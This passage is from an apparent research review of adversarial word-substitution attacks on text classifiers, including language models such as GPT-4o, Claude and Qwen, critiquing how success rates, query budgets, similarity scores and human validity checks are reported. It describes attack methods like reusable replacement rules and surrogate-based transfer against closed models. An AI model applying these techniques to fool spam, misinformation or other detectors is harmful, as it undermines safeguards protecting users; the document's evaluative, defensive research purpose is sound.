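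They then turned the successful replacements into general rules. On news items, rules such as replacing "cut" with "contract" and "executives" with "administrators" helped produce texts that fooled all 63 classifiers. Such rules can be reused on new texts without another search, like the lists of good words that Lowd and Meek found for spam. The rules probably work because the classifiers learned the same accidental patterns from their shared training data, so they may be less effective against a service trained on different data.

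### Transfer to large models

The newest evidence on large closed models comes from images. Zhang and colleagues used surrogates to add faint noise to 57 photographs, then asked chat models whether each photograph contained an object that was in it. The table gives the share of photographs for which the model wrongly answered no. It also gives results for the comparison method described earlier, both on its own and when started from the images made with surrogates.

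| Model | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% |

Transfer alone beat comparisons alone on four of these five models, and combining the two worked best on all five. For Claude Opus 4, the combination was about twice as successful as transfer alone. A surrogate's images can therefore be good starting points even when they don't fool the victim, and the attacker can then use the victim's answers to improve them.

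Zhang and colleagues also argue that more capable models are easier to attack this way because they compare inputs more accurately. Their Qwen results fit this, with the attack succeeding on 5.3% of images for the smallest model and 47.4% for the largest. Their Claude results don't, and neither do the text results from Formento and colleagues. On SST-2, GPT-4o's stated confidences were much better calibrated than Llama's, but CEAttack with 20 synonyms per word succeeded on 14.6% of reviews against GPT-4o and 25.9% against Llama. A more capable model may therefore give the attacker a clearer signal and still be harder to fool.

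The image results may not carry over to word substitution. An image attack can change every pixel slightly, in any direction based on the surrogates' gradients, but a short review has only a few words to replace and a limited set of synonyms for each.

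## What attack success rates measure

Published success rates for label-only attacks on BERT range from about 6% to 99%, even for the same attack on the same collection of reviews. Most of that spread comes from differences in which texts are counted, how many queries the attack may make and how much of a text it may change.

### Counting successes

The usual attack success rate covers only the texts that the victim model classified correctly to begin with. If $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before the attack and $A_1$ its after-attack accuracy, then

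$$\text{success rate} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

In experiments by Maheshwary and colleagues, the HLBB attack lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 7.4%. Of 1,000 snippets, BERT classified 860 correctly before the attack and 74 after it, so the attack succeeded on 786 of the 860, or 91.4%.

*LimeAttack* defines the success rate differently, as the share of all texts that the model gets wrong after the attack, which equals $1 - A_1$. For HLBB on MR this gives 92.6%, because the 140 snippets that BERT misclassified before the attack count as successes. Maheshwary and colleagues seem to have used the same definition, since six of the seven success rates they report for HLBB equal 100% minus the after-attack accuracy.

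The choice hardly matters for an attack that nearly always works, but it matters a great deal for a weak one. Under the second definition, an attack that never changes a label still gets a "success rate" equal to the model's original error rate. A rate $S$ of this kind can be converted to the usual one if the starting accuracy is known:

$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{1 - S}{A_0}$$

*PivotAttack* says its measures are consistent with those in *LimeAttack* but gives no formula for success rate. Its results suggest that it also counts the model's original errors as successes. Its main comparisons cover eight attacks, eight models and five collections, and all 320 success rates are higher than the model's error rate before the attack. This would be unlikely if the original errors were excluded.

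The share of words changed also suggests that PivotAttack's successes against Gemma 3 on Yelp include reviews the model had already misclassified. Successful attacks changed 0.6% of the words on average, which is less than one word in a review of average length (133 words). An attack has to change at least one word unless the model is already wrong. The successful attacks could instead have been on unusually long reviews, but that explanation fits the figure less well.

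### One attack, four success rates

Even with the right denominator, a success rate depends on the limits of the test. An attack with a query budget $B$, a maximum perturbation rate $h$ and a minimum similarity $\epsilon$ succeeds on a text $x$ only if it finds an $x'$ with

$$f(x') \neq f(x), \quad \text{queries} \leq B, \quad \mathrm{Pert}(x, x') \leq h, \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon$$

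Loosening any of the three limits can only raise the best achievable success rate. Four papers report results for TextHoaxer against BERT on Yelp reviews:

| Source | Queries allowed | Limit on words changed | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PivotAttack* | 100 | apparently 10% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | 25% | 58.3% | 8.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 200 | none stated | 97.1% | 17.2% |
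| Liu and colleagues | 1,000 | none stated | about 99% | 9.6% |

The 10% in the first row is an inference. *PivotAttack* gives a base limit of 10% for its own attack and no explicit limit for the others. But it excludes SST-2 sentences of ten tokens or fewer as too short to attack within its limit, and every attack it tested changed less than 10% of the words on average.

Yu and colleagues allowed ten times as many queries as Guo and colleagues but got a much lower success rate, so the query budget can't fully explain the gap. Two likely reasons for the lower rate are that Yu and colleagues set a 25% limit and allowed only four synonyms per word, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed 50.

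A small query budget can greatly lower the success rate when the attack is also limited to changing few words, though. TextHoaxer begins with a random start. When Liu and colleagues attacked a convolutional network on Yelp, their random starts changed 39% of the words, or about 51 words in a 133-word review. If the attack queries the model after each replacement, making those changes takes about 51 queries. HLBB's version of back-substitution then tests each changed word separately, which takes another 51. To get below 10% of words changed, the attack must still restore at least 38 words, at one query each. The total is about 140 queries, which is more than *PivotAttack* allowed but fewer than Guo and colleagues allowed.

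Under *PivotAttack*'s rules, TextHoaxer often fails even after finding a text that BERT misclassifies, because it runs out of queries before it can restore enough of the original words. Guo and colleagues count the same text as a success as soon as the label changes.

BERT misclassified 3.5% of the Yelp reviews before any attack. If *PivotAttack* counts those as successes, TextHoaxer's 5.8% corresponds to a usual success rate of only 2.4%, and the real gap is slightly wider. The two teams also used different samples of reviews, and perhaps different copies of BERT, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 97% and 6%.

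Limits on how much an attack may change a text also affect its success rate, as tests of TextFooler show. In the original tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded on 86.6% of the MR snippets that BERT had classified correctly, and on 92.8% without the similarity check. *LimeAttack* tested TextFooler with no limit on queries but required it to change less than 10% of the words, and TextFooler's success rate was 46.5%.

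A percentage limit is also much stricter for short texts than for long ones. Under the "less than 10%" rule, an attack may change 21 words in an average IMDB review, one in a typical MR snippet, and none in a ten-word sentence. An attack's lower success rate on short texts may therefore result from the limit rather than the model's robustness.

### Why less information can seem to help

Guo and colleagues compared five label-only attacks (LBA, HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack) with TextFooler, which has access to the confidence scores. These are the results against BERT with their smallest budgets.

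| Collection and budget | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: words changed | Label-only attacks: success | LBA: words changed | Other label-only attacks: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, 50 queries | 13.7% | 11.4% | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6–31.0% |
| AG's News, 100 | 16.1% | 6.3% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4–39.3% |
| Yelp, 200 | 32.2% | 7.7% | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2–34.2% |
| IMDB, 400 | 40.3% | 3.1% | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1–22.9% |

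Having the scores can't itself be a disadvantage, because an attacker could ignore them and run LBA. The comparison is between two strategies, and TextFooler's is badly suited to a small budget. On a 20-word snippet, it spends up to 21 queries on the original text and the deletions. That leaves as few as 29 for trying synonyms, and a single word can have up to 50 of them before filtering, so TextFooler often runs out of queries before it has finished with the first word or two.

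The label-only attacks all begin with the same random initialization, which takes few queries and nearly always succeeds if nothing limits how much it changes the text. They therefore all have the same 90.7% success rate, which measures that initialization. Only the quality of the final texts can show whether LBA searches better than HLBB.

Quality is hard to compare between attacks with different success rates, because papers average it only over texts where the attack succeeded. With 50 queries, TextFooler presumably succeeds only on the easiest snippets, where one or two replacements are enough. With 150 queries, its success rate on MR rises to 73.2%, and the share of words changed rises from 11.4% to 14.9% as harder snippets enter the average. For LBA, the share falls from 14.0% to 12.1% over the same range, because it uses the extra queries to restore words. Guo and colleagues leave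 TextFooler out of their quality ranking wherever its success rate is more than 20% below the others. This is reasonable, but it means the table never compares the two kinds of attack on the same texts.

*LimeAttack* includes a fairer comparison. It gave its own attack and TextFooler the same 10% limit and no query budget:

| Model and collection | TextFooler: success | Queries | LimeAttack: success | Queries |
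|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 46.5% | 51 | 47.6% | 821 |
| Convolutional network, MR | 60.9% | 52 | 62.5% | 269 |
| Recurrent network, MR | 65.8% | 50 | 61.2% | 253 |
| Convolutional network, AG's News | 32.1% | 44 | 38.1% | 879 |
| Recurrent network, AG's News | 30.5% | 47 | 35.4% | 975 |

The success rates are similar, but LimeAttack needed 5 to 21 times as many queries as TextFooler. Some of LimeAttack's successes probably come from keeping up to ten altered texts at each step, while TextFooler keeps one. This evidence suggests that access to the classifier's confidence scores mostly reduces the number of queries an attacker needs.

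Yu and colleagues also found label-only attacks ahead of score-based ones when each had 2,000 queries against BERT on IMDB. The label-only attacks TextHacker and HLBB succeeded on 81.5% and 77.0% of reviews, while the score-based particle swarm optimisation and genetic algorithm succeeded on 60.3% and 50.9%. The two score-based attacks are population searches, which normally take many thousands of queries on long reviews, and both improved rapidly when Yu and colleagues raised the budget. On the short snippets of MR, where 2,000 queries allow a more thorough search, particle swarm optimisation did slightly better than TextHacker (74.4% against 73.1%).

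### Similarity scores from different papers

If a success rate needs a similarity limit to mean anything, then similarity has to mean the same thing from one paper to the next. It doesn't. Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both report the cosine similarity between vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, and both attacked BERT:

| Attack and collection | Liu and colleagues: queries | Words changed | Similarity | Guo and colleagues: queries | Words changed | Similarity |
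|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack, MR | 1,000 | 11.1% | 0.742 | 150 | 14.4% | 0.874 |
| TextHoaxer, MR | 1,000 | 11.9% | 0.673 | 150 | 15.8% | 0.853 |
| HQA-Attack, IMDB | 1,000 | 3.6% | 0.892 | 1,000 | 10.1% | 0.929 |
| TextHoaxer, IMDB | 1,000 | 5.2% | 0.847 | 1,000 | 8.8% | 0.945 |
| HLBB, IMDB | 1,000 | 5.6% | 0.832 | 1,000 | 18.8% | 0.877 |

In every row, the second paper's texts have more words changed but higher similarity. On IMDB, HLBB changed more than three times as many words, and similarity was still higher. Fewer queries should make the results on MR worse, not better.

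Confusing cosine with angular similarity would not explain the gap between 0.742 and 0.874, because a cosine of 0.742 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, or an angular similarity of only 0.77. The teams may have used different versions of the encoder or prepared the texts differently. With a minimum similarity of 0.80, a text with HQA-Attack's average score on MR would be rejected in one paper and accepted in the other.

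Even a single paper can report similarity on two scales. *LimeAttack* reports an average similarity of 96.4% for its attack against BERT on SST-2 in one table and 94.6% in another, apparently for the same test.

Some attacks also have an advantage because they optimise the same measure used to grade them. HLBB, TextHoaxer and HQA-Attack all search for texts with a high similarity score. TextHacker doesn't, which may be why Yu and colleagues found that it scored lower on similarity than TextHoaxer on IMDB (0.82 against 0.86), although it changed fewer words. It is hard to know which attack's reviews a reader would find closer to the originals.

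LBA goes further, since its search rewards all four qualities that Guo and colleagues report. They chose the four weights by testing them against BERT on MR with 100 queries, which is also one of the cases in their main results. This probably makes LBA look a little better than it is, but not by enough to account for its lead. With the worst weights they tried, LBA changed 15.5% of the words, still fewer than the 16.2% changed by its closest label-only rival.

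### Language models as classifiers

Guo and colleagues also attacked three language models, using their smallest budgets. The success rates are again the same for every label-only attack. The table lists how many words LBA changed.

| Model | MR, 50 queries: success | Words changed | Yelp, 200 queries: success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | about 90% | 14.9% | 63% | 12.9% |
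| Vicuna 7B | about 97% | 11.4% | 75% | 9.8% |
| "GPT-4o" | about 72% | 19.8% | 51% | 22.3% |

Guo and colleagues call the last model GPT-4o, but give its full name as "GPT-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20". In OpenAI's product names, "tts" means text-to-speech, and a model that reads text aloud can't return a label. They probably attacked another member of the GPT-4o family, perhaps GPT-4o mini, so the results may not apply to the full GPT-4o.

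This model was the hardest of the three to fool, and the attacks had to change far more of each text. One attack changed 22.3% of the words, or about 34 words in a 152-word Yelp review, and the others changed 31% to 35%. Formento and colleagues allowed at most five changed words and required a minimum similarity to the original text, and their attack succeeded on 14.6% of SST-2 reviews against GPT-4o. These limits alone could explain much of the difference between 72% and 14.6%.

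*PivotAttack* reports results for two small language models, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. Both classified texts from a prompt alone ("zero-shot"). The researchers also trained a version of Qwen2.5 on each task ("fine-tuned"). Each cell below gives the model's starting accuracy, the reported success rate of PivotAttack with 100 queries, and what the usual success rate would be if the reported one includes the model's original errors.

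| Collection | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 81.7%; 39.8%; 26% | 89.0%; 16.1%; 6% | 98.3%; 3.9%; 2% |
| Yahoo | 19.6%; 88.7%; 42% | 23.7%; 93.5%; 73% | 64.0%; 46.2%; 16% |
| MR | 71.5%; 62.2%; 47% | 79.7%; 44.1%; 30% | 97.0%; 32.1%; 30% |
| Amazon | 79.7%; 34.9%; 18% | 88.5%; 21.8%; 12% | 97.1%; 6.5%; 4% |
| SST-2 | 61.0%; 54.6%; 26% | 85.3%; 52.6%; 44% | 95.8%; 29.6%; 27% |

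*PivotAttack* takes its high success rates as evidence that zero-shot models are very vulnerable, citing a 93.5% rate against Qwen2.5 on Yahoo questions with only 1.1% of the words changed. But Qwen2.5 had assigned 76.3% of those questions to the wrong topic, out of ten, before the attack. If the reported rate includes these errors, the attack added only 17 percentage points. On the same assumption, it added about 8 points for Gemma 3, which had already misclassified about 80% of the questions.

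The corrected rates for Yahoo are still high, at 42% and 73%, but low accuracy can inflate them too. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so up to half of Gemma 3's correct answers may have been lucky guesses. These are easy to overturn, since almost any change to the text may lead to a different guess. A useful control would be to make random replacements and count how many answers change.

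The correction also changes how much fine-tuning appears to improve robustness. On MR, the corrected success rate against Qwen2.5 is 30% both before and after fine-tuning, while the reported rate falls from 44.1% to 32.1%. Fine-tuning made the model right more often, but its correct answers were no harder to overturn. On Yahoo and SST-2, however, the corrected rate falls substantially.

The comparison on MR needs some caution, because 97.0% is a surprisingly high accuracy for this dataset. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, reached 97.6% in the same experiments, while BERT reached 85.0%. Some of the test snippets may have been in the training data.

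The same correction applies to the results for older language models in *LimeAttack*, on 100 MR texts with 100 queries each:

| Model | Starting accuracy | Reported success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92% | 25% | 18% |
| Flan-T5 Large | 93% | 28% | 23% |
| BART Large | 87% | 42% | 33% |
| DeBERTa Large | 79% | 52% | 39% |
| GPT-3 | 82% | 61% | 52% |

*LimeAttack* concludes that more accurate models are more robust. Part of that pattern is automatic if texts the model misclassifies before any attack count as successes, since a less accurate model then starts with a higher success rate. Most of the pattern remains when those texts are excluded, but five models and 100 texts are weak evidence for a general rule.

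None of these models is close to the strongest available in late 2026, though two of the papers date from that year. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used the larger Llama-3-70B alongside GPT-4o on four classification tasks. However, its attack uses a language model to generate the altered texts instead of searching for synonyms, so its results aren't evidence about word substitution.

### Comparing attacks under the same rules

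Even within one paper, the attacks may not face identical limits. *PivotAttack* lets its own attack exceed the 10% limit when it has queries left:

$$h = \min\left(h_{\max},\; 0.1 + \frac{B_{\mathrm{rm}}}{L}\right)$$

Here $B_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the number of remaining queries and $L$ is the length of the text. With 40 queries left on a 133-word review, the formula allows 40% of the words to change, unless $h_{\max}$ is lower. The paper's list of settings gives no value for $h_{\max}$.

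This flexibility may account for PivotAttack's lead in some tests. With a fixed 10% limit, PivotAttack succeeded against a recurrent network on 14.4% of Yelp reviews and 47.2% of MR snippets, while TextHacker reached 14.5% on Yelp and LimeAttack 48.3% on MR. If these two older attacks had the same limit, PivotAttack was slightly behind the best of them on each dataset.

Many of the leads are also small. Against BERT, PivotAttack beat the next-best attack by six percentage points on MR and three on SST-2, but it tied with HyGloadAttack, a label-only attack from 2024, on Yelp and lost to it on Amazon. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on Yelp, PivotAttack succeeded on 3.9% of reviews and the runners-up on 3.7%, a difference of two reviews out of 1,000. *LimeAttack* ran each attack five times with different random seeds and tested the differences statistically, which is better practice than most.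 But every run used the same 1,000 texts, so the tests don't show whether a lead would hold on another sample.

The software library TextAttack removes some of these problems. It builds each attack from four interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of limits, a way of changing the text and a search method. A researcher can change the search method and keep everything else the same, as Yoo and colleagues did when they compared score-based searches. The library also distributes trained classifiers, so different teams can attack the same model. Guo and colleagues attacked its BERT, convolutional and recurrent classifiers, and *LimeAttack* used its versions of the score-based attacks. But researchers using the library can still choose different limits, which account for the difference between TextHoaxer's 6% and 97% results.

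Another approach is to combine success and quality in one number. BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation, gives each altered text the score

$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

Confusion is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. The semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings, and the character similarity from the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. A text that fools the classifier with similarities of 0.8 and 0.9 scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The benchmark averages the scores over all attacked texts, including those where the attack failed.

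An attack can get a high success rate just by wrecking every text, but it can't get a high BODEGA score that way. Different results can still lead to the same score. An attack that succeeds on 90% of texts with a combined similarity of 0.4 scores 0.36, as does one that succeeds on 40% with a similarity of 0.9. The first produces more successful texts, but the second's are closer to the originals, which may matter a great deal to someone posting fake reviews. The score also leaves out the number of queries, so an attack that uses 50 could score the same as one that uses 50,000.

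A curve would keep this information by showing, for a fixed query budget, the share of correctly classified texts that an attack can alter successfully while changing at most 5%, 10% or 20% of the words. Guo and colleagues plot something close to this, the share of successfully attacked texts below each perturbation rate. Multiplying that share by the overall success rate gives the curve, and readers can then find the result at either a 10% or a 25% limit.

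## Whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack's success rate measures how often the classifier's label changes, but a changed label is a mistake only if the old label still fits the altered text. The usual argument is that it does, because the replacement words are synonyms and so the text keeps its meaning and its true label. A classifier that labeled the original correctly and now gives a different label must then be wrong. Jin and colleagues, for example, present TextFooler as preserving meaning, grammar and the category that people would choose.

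An altered text is valid if a human reader would still give it the original label. Some published examples are clearly valid, some are clearly not, and others are hard to judge.

### Checking the argument on published examples

Maheshwary and colleagues print several texts that HLBB altered to change BERT's label. In the simplest, "Highly watchable stuff" becomes "Exceedingly watchable stuff", and the label changes from positive to negative. The altered text keeps its meaning and is still positive, so BERT's new label is wrong.

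In another example, someone asks whether they can use two antivirus programs, Avast and AVG, to protect their computer, and HLBB replaces "computer" with "machinery". Although "machinery" is a poor synonym here, it exposes a real error, because the question is still plainly about technology and BERT now classifies it as music.

The argument fails in an example of textual entailment, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that larger ski resorts are 90 minutes away, and the second says that a 90-minute trip could take us to larger ski resorts. HLBB changes "ski" to "skating" in the second sentence only. BERT's prediction changes from "entailment" to "neutral", which is correct because the first sentence doesn't mention skating, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

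The original label can be doubtful too. HLBB changes "It's weird, wonderful, and not necessarily for kids" to "not definitely for kids", and BERT's label goes from negative to positive. "Necessarily" and "definitely" are not synonyms, although they come close after "not". The initial negative label is odder, because most readers would take "wonderful" as praise in both versions. Liu and colleagues give a similar example, a news item officially labeled "world" about curing children with gene therapy. After their attack replaces "children" with "enfants", three classifiers label it "science and technology", which seems to fit at least as well.

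Meaning is hardest to preserve in reviews, because the opinion often depends on a single word. In an example from Formento and colleagues, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" becomes "a blithely serious heed at young women". "Refreshingly" was the praise, "blithely" suggests carelessness, and "heed" makes no sense there. The rest of the sentence still hints at approval, so readers might disagree about the label.

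*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists clearer failures by TextFooler, in which many readers would agree with BERT's new label. TextFooler changed the description of a film from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and BERT's label went from negative to positive. It also changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which BERT labeled negative.

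### Why word vectors suggest bad replacements

Word embeddings usually give each word one vector, even if the word has several meanings. Formento and colleagues' attack changed the headline "Injured Heskey to miss England friendly" to "Wound Heskey to senorita England friendly", apparently because "miss" is also a title for a woman. In another news item, it changed "Unix System V" to "Unix System volts".

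WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms by meaning, could prevent such mistakes, but attacks that use it often merge the groups. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it", where "recommend" means to express a good opinion. WordNet's only other synonym for that sense is "commend". It lists "urge" and "advocate" under a different sense, to push for something, so an attack that merges the groups could produce "I highly urge it".

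Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items altered by PWWS, a score-based attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. Of 26,600 replacements, 20% matched the original word's sense, 75% were synonyms of a different sense of that word, and about 4% were other forms of the same word.

They then looked at the candidate lists behind other attacks. For each word that TextFooler had replaced in a collection of news items, they took 30 candidates from counter-fitted vectors and 30 from BERT, used in two ways. The table gives the average number of each kind:

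| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Counter-fitting keeps antonyms out of the candidate lists, as its designers intended, but only about one candidate in 25 is a WordNet synonym of the original word in any of its senses. Most label-only attacks take 50 neighbours instead of 30, and the extra neighbours are further from the original word, so their lists are probably worse.

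These figures somewhat understate the quality of the lists. WordNet's groups are small, so a reasonable replacement can end up under "other words". WordNet also separates senses that are close in meaning, and the software that assigned a sense to each word must sometimes have assigned the wrong one. Attacks also filter their candidates before using them. Even so, the term "synonym sets" overstates how close in meaning the listed words are.

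The search itself favours replacements that change a text's true label. Suppose 5% of possible replacements do this, and a good classifier correctly changes its answer for 90% of them. Suppose it also wrongly changes its answer for 1% of the harmless replacements. Out of 1,000 replacements, the classifier would change its answer correctly for 45 and wrongly for about 10. The attack would count both groups as successes, so more than 80% of its successes would be invalid, although 95% of the replacements were harmless. The invalid share would be even higher for a classifier that made fewer mistakes on harmless replacements.

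### Why similarity checks let them through

Most attacks also use a sentence encoder to compare the whole altered text with the original. Morris and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings on a standard set of sentence pairs. That is fairly good for ordinary sentences, but an attack produces pairs that share almost all their words. Such pairs tend to score highly even when the one word that differs decides the label.

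Formento and colleagues describe texts above their similarity limit of 0.84 as label-preserving. The Heskey item, with five words replaced, scores 0.87, and the item with "Unix System volts" scores 0.94.

Long texts make the problem worse, since one replacement in a 215-word review barely changes the score for the whole text. TextFooler reduces this effect by comparing only the replaced word and the seven words on either side. But Chiang and Lee found that neither sentence similarity nor word-vector similarity reliably excludes bad replacements. They also found that LanguageTool, a grammar checker used in some attacks, misses most wrong verb forms.

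Morris and colleagues tried to find out how strict the limits would have to be. They first used TextFooler to attack BERT and an older genetic algorithm to attack a recurrent network. For each combination of attack and dataset, they randomly chose 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

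People's judgments of whether an altered text keeps its meaning depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes if most of the words match, even when the meanings differ.

They then asked workers about pairs of words, and about texts produced under a range of limits. People agreed on average that the meaning survived when the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 between the two words and at least 0.98 between the two texts. (The second limit applies to a BERT-based encoder, so it doesn't transfer directly to the Universal Sentence Encoder.) Running TextFooler again with these limits and a grammar check gave the following results against BERT:

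| Measure | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, strict limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Success rate, strict limits without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Success rate, strict limits without the text limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |

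The limit on individual words reduced attack success the most, which fits Chiang and Lee's finding that the candidate lists are the main source of bad replacements. The grammar check made almost no difference.

The strict success rates probably underestimate how many valid adversarial texts exist, because tight limits also reject good replacements. For instance, the original TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which arguably keeps the same faint praise. The strict version found no adversarial text for that review.

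In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four word-substitution attack methods, combining human ratings of individual replacements with a probability calculation. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning, and that BERT is much more robust than attack research suggests.

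Judging texts by their individual replacements is a demanding standard when an attack changes several words. If each replacement independently had a 60% chance of being acceptable, a text with five would have only an 8% chance of all five being acceptable. But a single bad replacement in a long review may leave its label clear. The result from Hauser and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence that the texts lose some of their meaning than that their original labels no longer fit.

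### What human readers make of the texts

Attack papers usually test validity by asking people to label the altered texts. Maheshwary and colleagues gave evaluators a quarter of the IMDB reviews and SNLI sentence pairs that HLBB had altered, without the true labels. The evaluators chose the original label for 96% of the reviews and 92% of the sentence pairs. They also rated how close each altered text was in meaning to the original, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the ratings averaged 0.93 for IMDB and 0.90 for SNLI. Maheshwary and colleagues don't report how many evaluators they used.

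Liu and colleagues and Guo and colleagues ran studies with nearly the same design. Each team took 50 original texts per collection, altered them with each attack to fool BERT, and asked ten volunteers to label the results. The table shows how often the volunteers chose the original label:

| Attack | MR, Liu and colleagues | MR, Guo and colleagues | IMDB, Liu and colleagues | IMDB, Guo and colleagues |
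|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 82.6% | 62.8% | 84.4% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 84.8% | 66.0% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 84.0% | 67.5% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 87.4% | 65.2% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| LBA | not tested | 70.4% | not tested | 90.6% |

Each team's own attack came first in its study. More surprisingly, HQA-Attack's result on MR fell from 87.4% in its own paper to 65.2% in the other. Guo and colleagues allowed only 100 queries per MR snippet, while Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 in their main experiments and give no separate budget for the human study. With 100 queries, HQA-Attack changed 16.2% of the words, or about three per snippet, compared with 11.1%, or about two, in its own paper. One more bad replacement in a 20-word snippet could badly distort its meaning, but differences between the volunteers or their instructions may also have contributed.

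HQA-Attack's MR texts had an average similarity score of 0.85 in the paper where volunteers struggled with them and 0.74 in the paper where volunteers mostly succeeded. Texts with higher similarity scores should be easier for volunteers, but the two teams' scores aren't comparable.

Fifty texts are also too few to rank the attacks. Sampling error could move a figure of 65% by up to about 13 percentage points either way. That is probably too little to explain HQA-Attack's 22-point fall, but it is far more than the gap between most attacks in the same column. In its own paper, HQA-Attack leads TextHoaxer on MR by 13 answers out of 500.

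Neither study reports how accurately the volunteers labeled the unaltered texts, which is a more basic omission. People sometimes misread short, ironic film reviews, so some of the wrong answers may have nothing to do with the attack. But a volunteer who can't make sense of a review still has an even chance of guessing its label, so a score of 65% on a task with two labels is only 15 points above what guessing would produce.

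*Double Perturbation* (2021) includes a rare comparison of this kind. Its attack first alters a text slightly so that replacing one word with a synonym will change the classifier's answer. Annotators judged the sentiment of 100 original texts and 100 of these vulnerable versions, before and after the synonym replacement. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of the originals and 71% of the vulnerable versions. Even in the original texts, replacing one word with a supposed synonym was followed by a different human answer 15% of the time, either because the meaning changed or because the annotators judged inconsistently.

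Three larger studies looked at validity across several attacks. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words, and showed them its response to each change. The workers produced many adversarial texts and needed far fewer attempts than the best algorithms, but their texts were no more natural or faithful to the original sentiment. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts from word-based attacks and concluded that the attacks are impractical wherever a person reads the result. For AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark, human annotators checked the output of 14 attack methods. Around 90% of the generated texts either changed the meaning or misled the annotators as well.

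### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow, so Guo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge texts that five attacks had altered to fool BERT, with their smallest query budgets. They asked it for each text's label and whether it fully understood the text. Unlike the human studies, this test includes the judge's accuracy on the originals:

| Collection | Originals | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA | LBA texts "fully understood" |
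|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 91.5% | 60.6% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 62.4% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| AG's News | 89.4% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 61.0% | 88.8% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

Long reviews keep their original label much more often than short ones after alteration, probably because a long review expresses its opinion many times. Topics can also remain recognizable in damaged text. GPT-4o gave the original topic to 87.4% of the news items altered by LBA but fully understood only 15.5% of them. The 15.5% is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the original items GPT-4o fully understood.

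HLBB's result on IMDB reviews looks out of place. HLBB changed 22.9% of the words and LeapAttack changed 19.9%, yet GPT-4o recovered the original label for 61.0% of HLBB's texts and 88.9% of LeapAttack's. The volunteers' answers show a similar gap, so GPT-4o probably isn't the cause. HLBB may have chosen worse words, or something may have gone wrong when the team ran it.

GPT-4o's figures for MR and IMDB are within about four percentage points of the volunteers' figures for every attack, although the volunteers saw texts made with larger budgets. This suggests that a language model can estimate the average validity of an attack's output. It is less convincing as a judge of single texts because it is also a classifier, and the replacements that fooled BERT may fool it too. If it gives an altered text a different label from the original, the meaning may have changed or the model may have misclassified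 the text.

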